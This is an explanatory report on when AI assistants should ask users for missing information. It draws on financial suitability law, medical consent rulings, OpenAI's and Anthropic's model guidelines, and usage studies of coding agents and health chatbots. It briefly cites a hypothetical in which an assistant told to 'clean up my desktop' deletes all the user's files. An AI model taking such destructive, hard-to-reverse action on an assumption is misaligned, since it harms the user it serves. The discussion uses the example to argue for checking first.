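Doctors don't have to offer every possible option. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a heart patient's family argued that his doctor should have discussed anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen with him. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the doctor had judged the drugs inappropriate for the patient and other responsible doctors would have supported that judgement. Doctors therefore use medical facts to decide which options are reasonable, and patients use their own preferences to choose among them.

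### What a financial adviser must ask

MiFID II, the EU law on investment services, requires a firm to find out about a client's knowledge and experience, financial situation, ability to bear losses, objectives and tolerance for risk before it gives investment advice. A more detailed regulation from 2017 adds the client's income, assets and regular commitments and, where relevant, how long they want to hold the investment and what it is for. An EU adviser who recommended a share fund for the user's $20,000 without finding out about the April house purchase would probably break the law.

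The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, also has guidelines on how to word the questions. Firms should ask how large a loss a client would accept over a given period, not just whether the client feels comfortable with risk. Firms must also look for obvious inconsistencies in the answers, which the AI adviser in Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment often failed to do.

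A firm has to know more about a client when it has more influence over the client's decision. If the client withholds necessary information, the firm can't make a recommendation, but the client can still choose an investment without advice. If the product is complex, the firm must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, though it can give a warning and go ahead if the client refuses to answer. If the client asks to buy something simple, such as ordinary listed shares, the firm usually doesn't have to ask these questions.

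Since June 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required US brokers to reasonably believe that any investment recommendation they make to a retail customer is in that customer's best interest. They must consider the customer's investment profile, which includes age, other investments, tax status, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk.

If a customer leaves out some of this information, the broker can still make a recommendation if they know enough to justify it. In 2023, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, advised brokers to hold off on a recommendation when they don't know enough. This approach is closer than the EU rule to valuing each answer by its effect on the decision. A missing tax status might not change the advice about the $20,000, but a missing date could reverse it.

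Since April 2026, authorized firms in the UK have been able to offer *targeted support*, in which they suggest something designed for a group of people in similar circumstances. The firm needs enough information to place someone in the right group, but it doesn't have to assess their whole situation. This should help people who would otherwise get no advice. The danger is that a group such as "people in their thirties with $20,000 in cash" would include both the April house-buyer and people saving for retirement, so the firm would need to ask about large purchases before putting someone in it.

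None of these rules can ensure that an adviser uses the answers well. In Foerster and colleagues' study, Canadian advisers collected their clients' answers, but the clients' portfolios still depended heavily on which adviser they had.

### When these duties reach an AI assistant

An EU investment firm is as responsible for the suitability of its advice when an automated system gives it as when a human adviser does. ESMA confirmed in 2024 that firms' existing duties apply when they use AI, including when their staff use general chatbots for work.

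It is harder to say when the rules apply to an assistant that someone uses at home. EU law defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about particular financial instruments. Telling the user to put the $20,000 in an ordinary savings account isn't investment advice, because a bank deposit isn't a financial instrument. A general explanation of why people who need money soon tend to avoid shares isn't investment advice either. Telling the user to buy a named share fund because of their age and savings looks much more like investment advice, and a company that provides such advice as a business normally needs authorization.

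This leaves a gap, because unsuitable advice about cash can also be expensive. Someone who keeps retirement savings in a bank account for thirty years on an assistant's advice may lose far more than the house-buyer would in a bad market, but no suitability rule would have required the assistant to ask about their plans.

In the US, Regulation Best Interest applies only to brokers and their staff. It could cover an assistant inside a broker's app, and the more closely a message is tailored to one customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 might apply to a developer that charges for personal advice about shares or funds, but how it applies to a general chatbot subscription is much less clear. This may be one reason why, as Mint reported, Anthropic doesn't intend Claude to give investment advice.

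The duty under *Montgomery* belongs to the clinician advising the patient. A doctor who uses an assistant to prepare for a consultation still has to discuss the risks that matter to that patient. When someone asks a chatbot about back pain, no clinician is involved, and the ruling doesn't require the developer to make the chatbot ask about warfarin. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so people may be able to claim compensation for injuries from defective software. But a right to compensation doesn't specify what an assistant should ask, so for most conversations at home the developer decides what it should find out.

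### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the 2025 rules on clarification, a model had to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the user's time. It would usually attempt the task, state its assumptions and mention what other information would help. It was supposed to be more careful when a mistake would be hard to reverse, such as in a financial transaction. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) also gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate.

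For the savings request, this would mean stating an assumption about timing when the user only wants advice, but asking before moving the money. A stated assumption works as an optional question, since the user can correct it or keep reading. But the user has to notice the assumption, and Zheng and colleagues found that people often miss mistakes.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the section on context covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people prefer. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual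 de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of the new version's examples, in which a user is comparing job offers. The model can use a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided it makes this assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the new version of the spec with the old one and found them similar overall. Under the new version, a model should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request if it can, and otherwise ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with the user when it expects they might reject their own request after thinking about it.

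In one new example, a user asks the model to order chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby for under $20. The user has never told the model about an allergy, but an old order confirmation in their email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to find a restaurant, mention the old order, and ask whether to add a note about the allergy. OpenAI considers it wrong to order without mentioning the allergy or to add the note without asking.

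Adding the note silently would pass health information to a restaurant without the user's permission. The record could also be misleading, because the earlier meal might have been for a guest. Asking the user solves both problems, and the question takes a few seconds to answer.

thezvi agrees with the general point but finds the example odd, because pad Thai normally comes with crushed peanuts and a restaurant that serves it may contaminate other dishes. This objection also exposes a weakness in OpenAI's preferred question. If the allergy is the user's own, the important decision is whether to order pad Thai at all, and asking about a note makes that decision seem settled. "Pad Thai usually contains peanuts. Is this meal for someone with an allergy?" would be more useful.

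In another example, a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a lava cake, the model checks first. If they ask for one "even though I told you not to", it places the order. thezvi wants users to be able to make such rules harder to override. Someone saving for a house deposit might want this too, since after reading about soaring shares they could easily type the words that override their rule.

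The new version also warns models not to treat a prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. UK law takes much the same approach to surgery.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, emphasizes character and judgement more than detailed rules. Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and pay attention to the goals and unstated standards behind them. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as asking a question while continuing to work, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. But Claude should take special care before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

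Both companies therefore accept that questions take up people's time and that the risk of hard-to-undo mistakes justifies asking more of them. Unlike EU advisers, their models have no fixed list of facts they must collect before discussing investments. That makes sense for an assistant that also handles dinner orders and holiday plans, but a model that fails to identify the date as relevant may never ask for it.

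### Whether models follow the rules

Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that models follow it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested how well models followed their own developers' rules. They had GPT-4.1 write situations to test each rule and chose 20 per rule. A model from each developer then responded and judged whether its own responses complied. Anthropic's model complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These failure rates are notable because models might be lenient when judging their own responses, but the models are all old now.

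GPT-4.1 did less well on OpenAI's rule about regulated advice, which only licensed professionals may give. However, a low score doesn't always mean a response was bad. OpenAI's rule on imminent danger required models to acknowledge their lack of expertise and give only general advice. The AI judges therefore failed models that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save someone's life. A similar audit of clarifying questions would need to check whether asking was sensible in each case, because a model could follow a badly written rule perfectly and still ask a patient the wrong thing.

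### How health and finance features collect details

The main new health and finance features collect information largely by connecting to records. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026, lets users link medical records and apps such as Apple Health, and keeps health memories separate from other conversations. This separation protects privacy and should stop a diagnosis from influencing unrelated answers, but a user who asks about painkillers in an ordinary chat may get an answer that doesn't take their prescriptions into account.

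OpenAI has also released versions of its models for developers of healthcare software. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), these can search an index of medical evidence and cite what they find. That should help a model find out how ibuprofen interacts with warfarin, but the index doesn't show whether a particular patient takes warfarin.

ChatGPT's finance feature and the one Anthropic announced for Claude both read users' bank transactions. The table compares what an EU adviser must know with what an assistant could probably learn from those transactions.

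| What an EU adviser has to know | What linked accounts can show |
|---|---|
| Income, assets and regular commitments | Most of it, if the user links every account |
| Knowledge and experience | Past investments, but not whether the user understood them |
| Ability to bear losses | Savings and debts, but not an expected redundancy or a relative's support |
| Purpose and time horizon | Occasional hints, such as a payment to a surveyor |
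| Tolerance for risk | Past choices, which may have been an adviser's |

Linked accounts could spare users many tedious questions about income and spending. They reveal least about the user's plans and attitude to risk, which matter most to the advice about the $20,000. A sensible assistant would read the records first and then ask about those two things. With two years of detailed transactions, an assistant may seem to know its user so well that neither of them notices it doesn't know when the money will be needed.

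### Records of coding agents at work

The best records of when assistants ask come from software development, where agents can work for a long time between messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, found that on the most complex tasks the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

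Another Claude model sorted these stops by their apparent purpose. In 35%, Claude Code was offering a choice between approaches, and in 13% it was clarifying a vague or incomplete request. Most of the others served other purposes, such as gathering test results, requesting a password or asking for approval. Only about half of the stops therefore look like attempts to find out what the user wanted, so counting every pause would overstate how often Claude Code asks about preferences.

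New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for highly experienced users. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching for problems and stepping in, which is a form of act-then-correct.

Letting an assistant act first can work well for programmers, who can run the code, read the error messages and restore an earlier version. Savers can't test or undo an investment as easily, so records of programmers using assistants are weak evidence for letting a financial assistant act first.

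*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's Codex had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. It also reports that the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. Both trends make good questions more valuable, because an agent that misunderstands a long task can do hours of useless work, and a person running several agents has to divide their attention among the agents' questions.

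But these are unusually committed users. Fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts who used ChatGPT or Codex over four weeks had used Codex. The researchers were all OpenAI employees or paid contractors. They used an automated system to extract totals from messages and didn't read the messages themselves. The main results describe how much work people delegate, not how often Codex asked a question or whether the answer changed what it did.

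Organizations are already finding ways to manage agents' competing requests for people's attention. Wang and colleagues describe an internal study at Anthropic in which employees built tools to sort requests from their agents. They also report that OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can adjust how readily its customer-service agents refer cases to staff when few staff are available. Fewer referrals make sense when each one delays somebody else. But the threshold for referral should also depend on what could go wrong. Otherwise, when staff are busy, an agent could guess about a diner's allergy as readily as about their preferred table.

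### What people leave out of health conversations

Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, studied what people tell chatbots about their health. They searched two large public collections of chatbot conversations and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to remove those that weren't about health, along with homework, fiction and other unsuitable material. The resulting dataset, HealthChat-11K, contains about 11,000 English conversations with 25,000 user messages. Gemini also labelled the messages, using categories the researchers had developed with two clinicians.

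The messages were short, averaging 24 tokens (perhaps 18 words). Users asked for information almost four times as often as they did anything else, such as describing a symptom or giving their medical history. In conversations about mental health, however, people often began by explaining what was troubling them.

Some users gave important details only after their first question. One asked how to lower a laboratory test result, then mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done about it. Asking earlier what the clinician had said would have saved time. Other users asked for recommendations, then said a clinician had already ruled those options out. Paruchuri and colleagues report such cases as examples and don't estimate how common they are.

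Even a count of late disclosures would miss many gaps, because in 55% of the conversations the user sent only one message. Some of those users must have got what they needed, but others may have left out a vital fact and acted on the answer, and the records look the same in both cases.

The researchers also looked for leading questions, which ask about a particular treatment ("Will this drug work for my condition?") rather than which treatment is best. These made up about 23% of messages asking about treatments. Two clinicians independently reviewed 75 of them. One considered the treatment inappropriate in 26 cases and the other in 28, but both did in only 18. At least one clinician objected in 36 cases, or nearly half.

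Leading questions can mislead an assistant that tries to respect preferences. A user who asks what dose of a herb to take presumably wants to get better, and may have asked about the herb only because they have heard of no other remedy. If the assistant assumes they have already chosen a treatment, it may try to settle only the dose. It should ask what they are trying to treat before it asks how much they weigh. The clinicians' disagreement also suggests that no simple list of unsuitable treatments would identify every case where the assistant should ask this.

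HealthChat-11K has limits as evidence about present-day users. Its conversations came from public research collections, so people may have held back personal details. Some conversations were already years old, so the researchers mostly ignored the chatbots' replies. The dataset therefore shows what people wrote, but not how often chatbots asked for missing information.

### Whether an unasked question would have helped

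Logs don't record how a user would have answered a question the assistant didn't ask. Comparing conversations that included a question with those that didn't is a misleading way to estimate this, because assistants tend to ask about the hardest requests.

Suppose an assistant receives 100 ambiguous requests and 900 clear ones, and asks a question only about the ambiguous ones. Asking cuts the failure rate for ambiguous requests from 40% to 20%, and clear requests fail 5% of the time.

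| Requests | Failures in the log | Failures if the assistant never asked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ambiguous, with a question | 20 | 40 |
| 900 clear, without a question | 45 | 45 |

Questions halve the failure rate, but an analyst who knew only the log's figures might conclude that they quadruple it, because the recorded rate is 20% after a question and 5% without one. A log can also make questions look more helpful than they are. If patient, well-informed users are more likely to answer questions, their conversations may go well for reasons unrelated to the questions.

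Clicks are a poor measure of whether a clarifying question helped. Bing's records can show which clarification panels people used, but a person who ignored a panel may have missed it or already found the right page. A click doesn't show that a question was useful either, since participants in Zou and colleagues' 89-person study clicked on some of the poor questions.

Many failures also happen after the conversation ends, so the log doesn't record them. The house-buyer whose deposit shrinks in April may blame the market and never mention the loss to the assistant. A patient who bleeds after taking ibuprofen with warfarin will go to a hospital, not back to the assistant. In the log, both conversations might end with the user thanking the assistant for its help.

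Developers could learn more by adding some questions at random. When an assistant is about to answer without asking, it could save its draft answer and, in a small share of conversations, ask its best question first. If the final recommendation is the same as the draft, the user's answer made no difference to that decision. If "I need it in April" changes the recommendation from a share fund to a savings account, the developer has found a question the assistant should have been asking. This experiment exposes users to little more than a few seconds of inconvenience, unlike one that withholds useful questions.

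Asking a question can change a recommendation without improving it, because the user may misunderstand the question or the model may misuse the answer. In finance, the developer could ask users some months later whether they had needed the money earlier than expected. In health, doctors could compare the two recommendations without knowing which one came after the question, although they would need a way to check what the patient had said.
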